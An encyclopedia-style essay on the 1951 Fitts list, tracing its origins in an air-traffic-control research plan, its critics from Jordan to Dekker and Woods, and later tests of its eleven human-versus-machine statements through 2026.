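# The Fitts List (MABA-MABA) and the Allocation of Functions Between Humans and Machines

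## The 1951 report and its eleven statements

Function allocation means deciding which functions of a system a human performs and which a machine performs. A function is any work the system needs done, such as noticing an aircraft on a radar screen or working out when it will land. Designers face this decision whenever people and machines run something together, such as a cockpit, a power station, or a telephone exchange. The study of such designs is now called human factors, but American psychologists around 1950 called it human engineering.

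The Fitts list is the best-known attempt at a general answer. It consists of eleven short statements, six on what humans do better than machines and five on the reverse. It appeared on page 10 of *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), an 84-page research plan for air traffic control. The nickname MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", first appeared in 1970 and became common only in the 1980s. By then the list had long been the usual starting point for function allocation and a frequent target of criticism. Fitts himself had voiced doubts about it as early as 1962.

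### The commission and the problem

The Air Navigation Development Board, a US government body that planned future equipment for air navigation, paid for the report. The National Research Council's Committee on Aviation Psychology oversaw it, and Paul Fitts, who ran the aviation psychology laboratory at Ohio State University, edited it. Ten psychologists wrote it jointly: Fitts; Chapanis, Garner and Gebhard of Johns Hopkins University; Frick and Grether, who worked in Air Force laboratories; Henneman of Virginia; Kappauf of Princeton; Newman of Harvard; and Williams of Illinois. They started in earnest in June 1950, wrote a first draft during ten days in late August, and revised it three times with the help of more than twenty-five outside experts. They declined to say who had written which chapter, so nothing in the report ties the list to Fitts in particular.

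Fitts and colleagues reduced air traffic control to two requirements, safety and efficiency. Many aircraft head for the same place at about the same time and must land on the same runway, so the runway and the air just around it are the bottleneck. Controllers at the time kept arrivals apart by sending them to holding areas, where aircraft circled in stacks and usually changed altitude one at a time. In heavy traffic, delays occasionally reached several hours. Tighter scheduling of take-offs would not have solved this by itself, because aircraft did not stay evenly spaced in flight. On the Berlin Airlift, pilots who took off three or four minutes apart could not keep that spacing along the air corridors to the city. Fitts and colleagues expected the greatest gains of the next decade to come from better control of the terminal area, the 30 to 50 miles around an airport.

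Planning research on the people in such a system first required guessing what they would do. The 1951 report set out four possibilities.

1. Fully automatic control. There are no human operators, and human engineering deals only with producing and maintaining the machines.
2. Automatic control with human monitoring. Machines run the traffic, while people watch for trouble and take over in an emergency.
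3. Semi-automatic control. Machines do most of the work, and people routinely perform certain critical functions that call for reasoning, judgment or planning.
4. Human control with machine aids. People size up the situation, make the decisions and issue the directions, much as they did in 1951, but with far better displays, computers and communication links.

These four options are an early, coarse version of what later researchers called levels of automation, a scale of how much of a task the machine does. Fitts and his colleagues offered them to show the range and did not choose one, though they thought people would probably have "intensive duties" in air traffic control for many years. To narrow the options, they asked what people can do better than machines and what machines can do better than people.

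### The list

| Ability to ... | Better in 1951 | Reason or illustration in the 1951 report |
|---|---|---|
| detect small amounts of visual or acoustic energy | Humans | On a dark night the eye can pick up the flare of a match 15 miles away |
| perceive patterns of light or sound | Humans | People recognise their own car in any light, from any angle, under any amount of dust |
| improvise and use flexible procedures | Humans | People try many solutions to a problem; a machine tries only those its designer planned for |
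| store very large amounts of information for long periods, and recall the relevant facts when needed | Humans | Machines had memories, but were poor at the selective recall that a unique problem calls for |
| reason inductively | Humans | No machine had yet drawn a new principle from a mass of data, as scientists do |
| exercise judgment | Humans | An experienced controller can meet a new emergency by drawing on similar ones |
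| respond quickly to control signals, and apply great force smoothly and precisely | Machines | Pilots took 1.55 or 1.35 seconds on average to begin correcting an aircraft's attitude |
| perform repetitive, routine tasks | Machines | Machines make fewer errors, give more uniform responses and do not get bored |
| store information briefly and then erase it completely | Machines | People have trouble clearing one job's data from their minds before the next |
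| reason deductively, including computational ability | Machines | A computer can work through every deduction from a set of postulates, once people have built the postulates in |
| handle highly complex operations, i.e. do many different things at once | Machines | At full mental stretch, a person can attend to only one problem at a time |

The reaction times are the firmest numbers behind any of the eleven statements. They come from a 1947 Air Force study in which experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then showed them either the instrument panel or the ground and asked them to level the aircraft. Pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls when they had only the instruments, and 1.35 seconds when they could see the ground. Fitts and colleagues add that even under ideal conditions a person needs more than a tenth of a second to start moving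 a control after a signal. They write that an automatic pilot would "of course" be much quicker, but even for this comparison they give no figure for the machine.

Most of the other entries rest on illustrations like the match and the car. The report acknowledges that psychologists had nearly complete information in some areas, while in others their statements were "little better than informed opinions". It calls judgment a "nebulous" ability. It also qualifies the first entry, since engineers can build instruments that respond to wavelengths no eye or ear can pick up.

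The report also lists the abilities outside page 10, and the versions do not match. The discussion on pages 7 and 8 has five headings for humans and five for machines, while the summary at the front has six of each. The summary separates speed from power, and among the human abilities it has "memory" where page 10 has judgment, although "long-term storage" already appears two places earlier. This looks like a mistake. The chapter treats judgment and recall under a single heading, and whoever condensed it probably kept recall and dropped judgment. A list copied from the summary therefore has twelve items and omits judgment.

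Both halves of the list on page 10 open by limiting the comparison to "present-day machines", a limit that later quotations tend to drop. A few pages earlier, the authors say that any such list must carry a warning, because nobody can foresee what machines people will be able to build. The eleven statements are therefore observations about the machines of 1951, and how many still hold depends on how machines have changed since. The authors wrote that the statements "provide a starting point", but that designers would need much more specific information to find the best division of labour, and their first research recommendation was to gather it. They did not lay down the rule that readers usually take from the list, that each function should go to whichever side does it better.

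### Why machines should monitor humans

The same chapter draws a second conclusion, which is less famous than the list but much bolder. It concerns the second of the four roles, in which machines control the traffic and a person stands by in case they fail. This arrangement was, and remains, intuitive because machines break down.

Fitts and colleagues argued that having a controller monitor a machine and take over in an emergency often would not work. To take over, he has to understand the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it. Because he cannot know when an emergency will come, he must stay alert and well informed all the time. But people with little to do for long stretches become inattentive and bored, and sometimes fall asleep. A monitoring job is therefore "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for someone who has to stay alert. An alarm could force the controller's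 attention to the failure, but his first reactions might still be far from adequate.

From this the report concluded that human jobs should keep people active and be interesting in themselves. It also concluded, as a general principle, that "machines should monitor men". Its example was equipment that prevents anyone, in the air or on the ground, from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways had long worked similarly, with people moving the traffic and automatic devices doing most of the watching for collisions. The report conceded that people did monitor machines in industry, at electrical substations for instance, and that in special cases a person might be the more dependable monitor.

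For evidence they pointed to the British psychologist Norman Mackworth. During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The longer they watched, the more of the submarines' blips they missed, even though they were trained and had every reason to try hard. The National Research Council chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that the Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to find out why.

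Mackworth built a substitute for the radar screen, a blank dial with a single pointer. According to See's *Vigilance* (2014), the pointer moved 0.3 inches every second and occasionally jumped 0.6 inches. Subjects had to press a key at each double jump. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that there were twelve double jumps every twenty minutes, or about one movement in a hundred. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour rest between them.

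Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then more slowly until the end of the two hours. A half-hour break restored it completely. Mackworth also had one group wait for telephone instructions while they watched. The wait lowered their performance overall, but they improved sharply after an hour, when the single message came telling them to try harder. Telling another group in advance to expect more signals when a (fictitious) aircraft entered a danger zone made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of some 75 years of this research, counts both the telephone call and the rest break as interruptions, and adds that feedback on performance also helped but urging people to be especially attentive did not. The call may therefore have helped more by interrupting the watch than by encouraging the group to try harder.

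Many later experiments found the same decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Its size depends on what people are watching. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared the results of 37 studies and found that for stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the loss was small and complete in about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced bigger losses, a difference he attributed to tired eyes. Mackworth's pointer moved, so some of the decline Mackworth measured may have had little to do with attention. Teichner also complained that experimenters gave subjects too little practice and seldom established how visible the signal was before the watch began.

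Mackworth's experiments support the first half of the 1951 argument, that people left to watch for rare events soon miss more of them. A loss of a tenth is modest, but it sets in within half an hour, and a controller's shift lasts far longer than that. The second half, about taking over from a failed machine, goes beyond Mackworth's evidence, because nobody in his experiments had to take over anything. It rests on reasoning about what a controller needs to know, which seems sound, but the report had no experiment to support it.

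They partly admitted this. In the chapter they state the conclusion with some confidence, but in their research programme the claim that people cannot efficiently monitor automatic equipment is a hypothesis that "needs to be tested", perhaps by surveys of power plants and military lookout posts. Morris Viteles, the psychologist who chaired the sponsoring committee, was more doubtful. In his foreword he singled out the view that men are "extremely poor monitors of machines" as one that readers might well question. He thought research could settle the matter and was glad the authors had raised it.

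### An example: spacing the arrivals

The list and the monitoring argument can pull a designer in opposite directions. A simple case, with invented numbers, shows where.

Suppose a runway can take one landing every two minutes. Aircraft A is 30 miles out, B is 33 and C is 36, on different approach paths, all flying at 180 miles an hour, or 3 miles a minute. Without intervention, they would arrive after 10, 11 and 12 minutes. B therefore has to arrive one minute later, by flying 3 extra miles or slowing to 165 miles an hour. C then has to land at minute 14, two minutes later than it otherwise would. A fourth aircraft one minute behind C would need a three-minute delay, and each further aircraft at the same spacing would need one minute more.

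The job has at least four parts. The first is detecting each aircraft on a cluttered radar screen. By the list, this is human work, since people are better at picking up faint signals and recognising patterns. The second is computing the delays, which is clearly work for the machine because it is faster at arithmetic and can handle every aircraft at once. The third is remembering, which is divided between the two. A machine is suited to storing B's new speed, which matters for a few minutes and should be erased once B has landed. But an experienced controller can recall at the right moment what happened the last time a thunderstorm closed half the approach paths. The fourth is breaking the sequence and improvising a new one if C reports that it is short of fuel. By the list, this is also human work, because it takes flexibility and judgment.

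This allocation looks sensible at first and resembles the third of the four roles, but it causes trouble once the system runs well. Because the machine works out the sequence, the controller no longer has to think about why B is behind A. On most days nothing goes wrong, so detecting becomes waiting for the rare aircraft that strays from its slot, which is close to the task in Mackworth's clock test. When C calls, the controller is the right choice according to the list but may have lost track of the traffic. The designer has followed all eleven statements and arrived at the arrangement that the same chapter warns against.

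One solution based on the report's own principles is for the controller to choose the landing order, which keeps him busy and informed. The machine would compute the paths and reject any order that would put two aircraft in the same place. The controller may well choose a worse order than a machine would. A comparison of abilities does not show this disadvantage, because it comes from how the parts of the job fit together.

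### What the list leaves out

Fitts and colleagues said that a designer must also weigh several considerations that a comparison of abilities misses, including money. They thought that for any fixed budget, one combination of people and machines is probably the most efficient, and that knowing whether people or machines are better at each task provides only part of the data needed to find it.

Training also mattered. Controllers keep track of flights on progress boards, and assistants had learned the job by watching them use the old boards. Most control centres had set up the new boards so that the assistant could not see what the controller was doing, which removed this training even though the division of work had not changed. The Civil Aeronautics Administration, the federal agency that ran the centres, might now have to open special schools. The length of controllers' careers was another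 concern. Many controllers said that fifteen years was a long time to last in the job, and there were few posts for them to move on to.

Automation can also erode skill. A pilot who relies too much on the automatic pilot may get worse at flying by hand, and one who routinely uses automatic landing equipment may get worse at landing without it. In the spacing example, controllers who have let a machine compute the sequence for years would be out of practice when it fails. The list treats human abilities as fixed, although Fitts and his colleagues knew that some of them depend on how tasks are allocated.

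The last item was maintenance. Automatic equipment needs people to adjust, calibrate and check it, and those people make mistakes. Fitts and his colleagues pointed out that a calibration error can have much the same consequences as an operator's error, so switching to automatic equipment would not eliminate human error but would move some of it from the control room to the workshop.

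## The objections, from Fitts in 1962 to Dekker and Woods in 2002

Paul Fitts was among the first to turn against the list. In 1962 he wrote that he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list", and he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". Two pages earlier in the paper, he had made an argument that partly explains why.

### The paradox of comparison

If psychologists fully understand how a person performs a function, they have a mathematical model of it, and an engineer can use that model to build a device or write a program that performs the function at least as well. So when no machine can match a person at something, this shows only "our ignorance of the answers to fundamental problems of psychology". On this view, the human half of the list consists of functions that psychologists don't yet fully understand, and it should shrink as they learn more.

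The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that to compare a person with a machine, a designer has to describe the person in terms that also fit machines, such as speed, accuracy and capacity. On those terms, engineers can usually build something better. Once a man is comparable to a machine, Jordan wrote, "we do not really need him any more", and a designer who keeps comparing will end up trying to "design the man out of the system". James Reason, a British psychologist known for his work on human error, presented the problem as a dilemma in 1987. A machine should do a task if someone can describe it exactly, and otherwise the task falls to "the ill-defined flexibility of a human being". Comparing abilities seems pointless either way, since the machine is the better choice in the first case and there is nothing to measure in the second.

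The 1951 report withstands this objection better than one might expect, because Fitts and colleagues never claimed to have specified the human abilities they listed. They wrote that psychologists still understood flexibility only incompletely, and that nobody had yet built judgment into a machine. They even gave Reason's second case as advice, writing that to the extent that designers fail to reduce everything to "logical, pre-set procedures", they need people around who can make judgments. Their entries on improvisation, induction and judgment mostly recorded what engineers could not yet do. This defence holds for each ability only until someone works out how to specify it. The ability then becomes a candidate for the machines' half of the list, as Fitts himself pointed out in 1962.

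The paradox confuses how well a person does something with how the person does it. Comparing people with machines requires only a measure of how well each performs. By 1951 psychologists had measured the limits of the human senses in detail. They knew that the eye can pick out a black wire a sixteenth of an inch thick against a clear sky from a quarter of a mile away, and that the ear was far more efficient at very low energies than any existing microphone. They could make these exact comparisons, in which people did better than machines, without knowing how to build an eye. Fitts's argument requires an account of how people do a task, plus the time and money to turn it into equipment. It is therefore a good argument about the long run, but a weaker one against a designer who has to choose equipment for next year. Reason's second case also assumes that somebody must describe a task before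 a machine can do it, which is not true of machines that learn from examples.

### Jordan's alternative

Jordan began by asking why research on allocating functions had made so little progress. Two experienced practitioners, Swain and Wohl, had reviewed how designers divided work between people and automatic test equipment. They concluded that no adequate systematic method existed, and that ten years of research had brought the field no closer to one than the 1951 report had.

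Jordan wrote that the facts in the existing versions of the Fitts list "are all correct". He objected to how designers used them, which was to compare people and machines and give each function to whichever performed it better. He thought this was a mistake because people and machines differ in kind. People, he wrote, can adapt but do not perform reliably in the same way each time, while machines are consistent but have "no flexibility whatsoever". Because each has what the other lacks, he argued, a designer should combine them. This view is now known as complementarity.

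Jordan would have designers ask how a person and a machine can perform a function together, rather than which of them performs it better. When arriving aircraft have to be put in order, for example, the computer can apply the same spacing rule every time, and the controller can change the order whenever something unusual happens. A designer who only compared their abilities would have to assign the whole job to one or the other.

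Jordan's own sentence about flexibility and consistency is a comparison, and close to a one-line version of the Fitts list. Nobody could know that people and machines complement each other without first comparing them. Jordan is really rejecting the step from "the machine does this better" to "the machine should do this alone". That is a fair objection to how designers used the list, but less so to the 1951 report, which had not laid down any such rule.

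His complaint about describing people in machine terms does apply to part of the report, though. In the fourth chapter, Fitts and colleagues treat the controller as a link in a communication system and measure the information he receives in bits, the unit communication engineers use. A choice between two courses of action takes one yes-or-no signal, and a choice among twenty takes at least five. This is useful for designing displays, but an engineer would describe a telephone relay the same way. The foreword quotes a warning from one of the report's own reviewers, Thomas Gordon of the University of Chicago, that human output "is not always simply a function of input" and that human engineering must not rely exclusively on a machine model of behaviour.

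### From either-or to stages and levels

By the 1990s many researchers had grown tired of assigning whole functions to either humans or machines. In the best-known alternative, a model published in 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting on the decision. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

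*Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) presents a ten-level version of the scale. At the bottom, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests one option at one level, carries it out if the person approves at the next, and gives the person a limited time to veto it at the level above that. At the top, the computer decides and acts without consulting anyone. In the air traffic example, radar could gather the positions and a computer predict the arrival times with hardly any human help. The computer might then only suggest a landing order, and the controller would issue the instructions by voice.

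The model is still in use. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), for instance, draws on it to discuss how scientists should divide work with AI systems. It gives designers a much better vocabulary than the either-or choice did, but no way to choose a combination. Four stages with ten levels each make 10,000 combinations, and choosing among them on evidence would require a great deal of data on how people perform under each. Jamieson and Skraaning object that these data largely do not exist. They quote Harold Price, who wrote in 1985 that such data "do not now exist, and they probably never will", and they think his prediction has proved correct.

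### Dekker and Woods: the substitution myth

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, went further and rejected every method of deciding "who does what". They thought refining these methods would not help, because all of them share one assumption. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* explains the title as a joke about lists of automation levels, which give the impression that a designer can produce a working system by saying "abracadabra".

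The assumption is called the substitution myth, a name Sarter, Woods and Billings coined in 1997. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) defines it as the belief that new technology can replace human functions, and so improve a system's output, without fundamentally changing how the system works. Someone who believes this sees work as a fixed quantity, so if a machine takes over 40 percent of it, the person's remaining 60 percent is unchanged.

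Dekker and Woods reply that the real effects of automation are qualitative. A new machine changes the work people do, and people then adapt their skills and routines to it. For the same reason, they reject the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses". As Dekker put it in 2005, using a computer's strength "creates new human strengths and weaknesses", often unanticipated ones, rather than simply cancelling out a human weakness. If that is right, any list of abilities drawn up before the machine arrives describes people doing a job that will no longer exist afterwards.

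Much of the early evidence came from cockpits. Sarter, Woods and Billings described "automation surprises", in which an automatic flight system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. Pilots of such aircraft have to keep track of which mode the system is in and what it will do next, a task that did not exist before the automation.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, retell a case that Cook and Woods had studied in 1996. Anaesthetic teams had received new equipment for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass, and they had to invent a set-up routine to follow rapid changes in blood pressure on it. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled every channel, zeroed the sensors and called up a particular window on the screen. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although somebody had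 to rebuild it every time. The equipment had taken over part of the monitoring and created a new job that nobody had allocated. The case shows that automation changed the work in a way its designers had not planned for, although perhaps they could have, since a better monitor would have remembered its settings.

The same authors also point to the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing insisted that pilots who had flown earlier 737s needed no new training, and did not tell them about software meant to smooth out the differences between the models. That software contributed to two fatal accidents. Boeing seems to have acted on the substitution myth, though few people would defend it if asked directly.

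### Getting along together

Dekker and Woods propose replacing the question of "who does what" between people and automation with "How do we make them get along together?" This is rather vague on its own. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) makes it more specific by naming two properties that designers should build in from the start. Observability means that users can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next. Directability means that they can easily redirect it when they see a need to.

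In the aircraft-spacing example, aircraft A, B and C would reach the runway after 10, 11 and 12 minutes, the runway takes one landing every two minutes, and a computer works out the delays. The computer creates new work for the controller. He has to enter whatever it cannot sense, such as a pilot's report of ice, and he has to understand why it put the aircraft in a particular order before he can safely overrule it. He also gains a strength, because he has time to study the weather, and a weakness, because he no longer builds up a picture of the traffic by doing the sums. A designer who believes in substitution would not expect these changes, because he assumes the controller will do everything he did before except the arithmetic.

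Now suppose C reports at the start that it is short of fuel. If the system is observable, the controller can see that the computer plans to land B at minute 12 and C at minute 14. If it is also directable, he moves C ahead of B and leaves the computer to recalculate. C lands at minute 12 with no delay. B lands at minute 14, so it has to lose three minutes instead of one, perhaps by flying 9 extra miles. If he could only switch the computer on or off, he would have to do all the calculations by hand when he was busiest.

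### The Un-Fitts list

Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues, including Woods, proposed an alternative list in *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym* (2002). They objected that the Fitts list dwells on human shortcomings and encourages designers to compensate for them. Their "Un-Fitts list" starts from the limits of machines and pairs each statement about ability with a reason why the human or the machine needs the other.

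| Limits of machines | Machines need people to ... | Abilities of people | People create machines to ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have little sensitivity to context | keep them aligned to the context | They are highly sensitive to context, depending on knowledge and attention | help them stay informed of events |
| They recognise changes and anomalies only within the categories built into them | stabilise them when the world changes | They readily recognise changes and anomalies | correct their perceptions, since instruments stand between them and events |
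| They adapt poorly to change, and only within set goals | repair their built-in categories | They adapt well to change, guided by their goals | bring about useful change as situations shift |
| They are not "aware" that their model of the world is itself part of the world | keep the model in line with reality | They know that their own model is part of the world | keep putting their models of the world into practice |

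The new contribution is in the second and fourth columns, which make Jordan's complementarity specific enough for a designer to check. For each machine, the designer can ask who will notice that its categories no longer fit, and what will help that person notice. But the first and third columns still compare people with machines, and they depend on the machines of 2002 just as the 1951 statements depended on those of 1951. If engineers build a machine that is sensitive to context, the first row will need rewriting.

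### A quotation that Fitts did not write

Some of the criticism rests on a misreading of the 1951 report. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that the whole field of human factors inherited its view of people as unreliable parts from Fitts. As evidence, they twice quote him, citing page iv of the report, as saying that we have been busy perfecting machines and tools but "have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself". They present the Fitts list as a product of this interest in improving the worker.

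The quoted sentence is on page iv, in a foreword signed by Morris Viteles, who took it from what he calls an early nineteenth-century textbook in applied mechanics. A footnote names the author as Dupin. The passage goes on to rank the worker above every other instrument, because the worker observes and corrects himself. Viteles then says that psychologists had followed this approach for most of the twentieth century, selecting and training workers to suit existing equipment. He quotes Dupin to describe what the new field was leaving behind. In the previous decade, he writes, people had come to accept that "machines should be made for men; not men forcibly adapted to machines". The quotation therefore supports nearly the opposite of what Hollnagel and Dekker use it for. They also name training as the first of Fitts's three main remedies, although the report says that it does not deal directly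 with training.

Hollnagel and Dekker's other quotation is genuine. Fitts and colleagues did discuss "the relative fallibility of a man to a machine", and concluded that machines can generally carry out specific functions with fewer errors. But just before that passage, they noted that automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely when overloaded in disasters, and that informed people thought human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through. They were unsure how far this generalised, but they named flexibility as one of the greatest benefits of having people in a system. This is close to what Hollnagel and Dekker say about human variability seventy-three years later. Without Dupin's sentence, Hollnagel and Dekker's account of where the opposite view came from is much weaker, though the operating-theatre case still supports their argument that variability keeps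 systems running.

### The replies

Gavan Lintern, a human factors researcher, replied to Dekker and his co-authors that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously propose abandoning function allocation. Engineers have to decide what to build, which means deciding what the machine will do.

Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou, who defend the Fitts list as a scientific theory, grant that complementarity draws attention to things designers should consider. But they also object that it gives designers no way to decide whether to automate a given function, and that it is hard to test because it makes no predictions precise enough to compare with data.

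The first objection is correct. Consider two designs for the arrivals. In one, the computer proposes a landing order and the controller can change it. In the other, the controller chooses the order and the computer blocks anything unsafe. Both can be observable and directable, and in both the person and the machine might get along well, so Dekker and Woods' question doesn't settle which to build. Woods may not have thought the older question hopeless. *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) summarises a 1997 debate on the motion that allocating functions "can never be done on a rational basis", and Woods spoke against it. This is weak evidence of what he believed, because debaters do not always choose their side.

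The second objection goes too far, because the claim that automation changes the work makes predictions in particular cases, even though "people and machines are complementary" is indeed hard to refute. Researchers could put controllers in a simulator with each of the two designs, have C report a fuel shortage without warning, and count how often the controllers had lost track of the traffic. Finding no difference would count against the critics. The experiment would compare one team of people and machines with another, which avoids Jordan's objection to comparing a person with a machine.

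Fitts and colleagues wanted laboratories where researchers could vary an entire system, operators included, and repeat the same conditions exactly. They also recommended "tests to breakdown", in which researchers load a system until it fails. They reasoned that one system may do slightly better than another in light traffic but collapse completely in heavy traffic, while the other still handles some of the load.

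## How the eleven statements have fared, 2011 to 2026

### A theory of what gets automated

De Winter and Dodou defended the Fitts list in a 2011 paper. Engineers had complained for decades that the list did not help them design anything, and de Winter and Dodou replied that it should not have to. They read it as a scientific theory that explains which functions people have already given to machines, and judged it by six criteria that cognitive scientists use to judge their models.

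De Winter and Dodou began with plausibility, stating the list's underlying assumption as a rule: if a machine surpasses people at a function, designers must automate it, and if not, automating it makes no sense. The rule ignores fatigue, job satisfaction, cost and much else. They thought these omissions were justified because other researchers' more detailed methods tended to cover narrow areas, and many had never been used outside the laboratory. On explanatory adequacy, they pointed out that the eleven statements do not contradict one another and rest on what psychologists knew about overload, boredom and short-term memory.

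The list clearly meets the criteria of interpretability and simplicity, since anyone can read it in a minute. The only simpler versions de Winter and Dodou could find were Jordan's sentence about flexible men and consistent machines, and Sheridan's remark that people should deal with the "big picture" while computers cope with the details. Descriptive adequacy means fit with the data. In most automated systems, computers gather data and work the controls while operators diagnose faults and plan, much as the list suggests. The last criterion, generalisability, means holding for new cases. The list covers both physical and mental work, and de Winter and Dodou argued, more tentatively, that it had also held up over time.

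The list's fit with the data is less impressive than it looks, because the list was partly a record of what engineers had already automated by 1951. Fitts and colleagues wrote that machines generally excel "in the kinds of things we have already turned over to them", so it is not surprising that engineers went on automating the same things. The list also fits poorly with the many automated systems that leave a person watching for rare faults, which is repetitive, routine work that the list assigns to machines.

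Designers could not rely on even a good description of past automation to decide what to do next. Engineers may have automated whatever was cheap or easy, and designers who followed a rule drawn from those choices would repeat their mistakes. De Winter and Dodou accepted that the theory was not meant to guide engineering decisions. Yet they faulted complementarity for offering no way to decide whether to automate a given function, although by their own account the list is not meant to do this either.

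Their argument about time was weaker still. They named several developments that seemed to count against the Fitts list: computers a billion times faster than in 1951, machine learning as a form of induction, statistical predictions that competed with human judgment, and programs that beat people at chess and, in some conditions, at recognising faces. They discounted these because the promises of "strong" AI from the 1960s had not come true, and people in highly automated systems still kept track of the bigger picture and improvised. That was correct in 2011, but it defends the list only while machines stay roughly that good, and Fitts and his colleagues had refused in 1951 to predict how good machines would become.

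The rule that each function should go to whichever performs it better, human or machine, might hold over time. The eleven statements are more like measurements used to apply that rule, which someone has to keep updating. De Winter and Dodou partly conceded this when they wrote that the list was "perhaps no longer completely valid" in every statement.

### What people believed in 2015

De Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, asked 249 engineering master's students whether humans surpass machines or machines surpass humans for each of the eleven statements. The students answered with an electronic voting system. Another 2,948 people from 103 countries answered the same questions through a crowdsourcing website.

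Respondents rated machines better at detection, perception and long-term memory, where the 1951 report had favored humans. They still rated humans better at improvisation, induction and judgment. De Winter and Hancock add that the 1951 report had anticipated some of these disagreements, for example in its caveat about instruments that outdo the eye and ear.

Even with many respondents, the survey measured beliefs, not performance. The memory statement also combines two abilities, storing a lot of information and recalling the relevant part at the right time. A respondent would judge machines better at this when thinking of a hard disk, but might not when thinking of an experienced controller in an emergency.

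### One task divided four ways

Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) tested performance directly in *Fitts' List Revisited*. Twenty-six people worked with a robot arm on a simplified version of blending, which means grinding damage off a surface such as an aircraft fan blade. The surface was a computer screen lying flat under clear plastic, and the damage was three black rectangles. Participants removed the damage by holding a tool over each rectangle and pressing down. Pressing harder removed it faster, up to a limit of 40 newtons, roughly the weight of a four-kilogram object. Pressing where there was no damage created new damage, called overblending.

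The job had two parts, positioning the tool and applying force, and either the person or the robot could do each. Every participant did five trials of each of the four combinations, in varying order. When the robot did both parts, the person supervised and pressed a button if it strayed. Mol and colleagues had programmed it to stray at fixed points so that the supervisor would have errors to detect.

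| Measure | Person does both | Person positions, robot presses | Robot positions, person presses | Robot does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time, median seconds | 110.0 | 112.9 | 109.3 | 90.7 |
| Overblending, median points | 0 | 21 | 12,368 | 5,269 |
| Effort, median, 0 to 100 | 68.5 | 50.5 | 61 | 13 |
| Frustration, median, 0 to 100 | 24 | 29 | 66 | 10 |
| Usefulness of the system, mean, −2 to 2 | 0.18 | 1.04 | −0.01 | 0.66 |
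| Participant's own autonomy, median, 1 to 21 | 20.5 | 18.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

Mol and colleagues expected people to do better at positioning and the robot at pressing, and this was clearly the better of the two mixed arrangements. It caused less overblending, frustration and physical strain than the reverse, and people found it more useful and satisfying. Handing over the positioning also reduced people's sense of autonomy far more than handing over the force did. Completion times did not differ significantly between the two arrangements, and mental demand was about the same in all four conditions.

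Compared with working unaided, though, the favoured split made the work physically easier but no faster or more accurate. The robot working alone was the fastest. Participants rated it second for acceptance, not significantly below the favoured split, although they felt much less useful and engaged.

Mol and colleagues also write that full automation produced the least overblending, but their medians contradict this. It did produce the narrowest spread, with the middle half of its results between about 4,000 and 8,200 points, compared with 0 and 11,900 for unaided work. That fits the 1951 claim that machines are more uniform. But the errors that the researchers built in probably account for much of the damage, so we can infer little from this condition about how accurate such a robot would be.

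The experiment is good evidence that the way a job is split matters, even when the person and the robot stay the same, but it is weaker evidence for the list. Only one of the eleven statements plainly applies, which is that machines apply force smoothly and precisely. The list does not mention positioning a tool, and following a set path over a rectangle looks like the routine work it assigns to machines. The robot also held the tool to its path so stiffly that participants may have struggled against it, so the result may not show that people are better at positioning. Jordan could also have claimed the result as support, since the most successful arrangement combined the person and the machine. The participants were mostly young men who used each arrangement only briefly, so the results are little guide to a full shift of supervising.

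### Induction and improvisation

By 2025 de Winter was no longer discounting AI. De Winter and Eisma (2025) argue in *Ergonomics and human factors* that their field lags behind it, and complain that critics still reject the Fitts list "stereotypically". They had a Google model rate pictures of nine instrument dials, and its ratings correlated strongly with how quickly and accurately 176 people had read the same dials in a 1949 study by Walter Grether, one of the 1951 report's ten authors. Grether's well-known results may have been in the model's training data, so the demonstration is suggestive but not a strong test.

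The harder cases are the abilities that respondents in 2015 still assigned to people. Fitts and colleagues illustrated induction, the step from masses of empirical data to a new principle, with the example of Einstein. They thought the original idea behind his theory came from induction and many later refinements from deduction.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two major mathematical results from 2026 to which AI systems contributed: computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation, in the proof-checking language Lean, of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which bears on how prime numbers are distributed. A proof is a chain of deductions, and the 1951 list gave deduction to machines. But Fitts and colleagues had imagined a computer that examines every possible deduction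 from its postulates and rejects the invalid ones. Navier–Stokes allows far too many deductions for any computer to do that, so something has to suggest which ideas are worth following. That is close to the step they credited to Einstein's induction.

These results therefore only partly match the definition. They required new ideas, but mathematicians do not usually derive proofs from large amounts of empirical data.

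A set of games called ARC-AGI-3 tests induction more directly, and also tests improvisation. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules by seeing what their actions do. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI model scored 0.5 percent, according to R&D World. Within months, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels it completed, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize (2026) says in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected people to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency.

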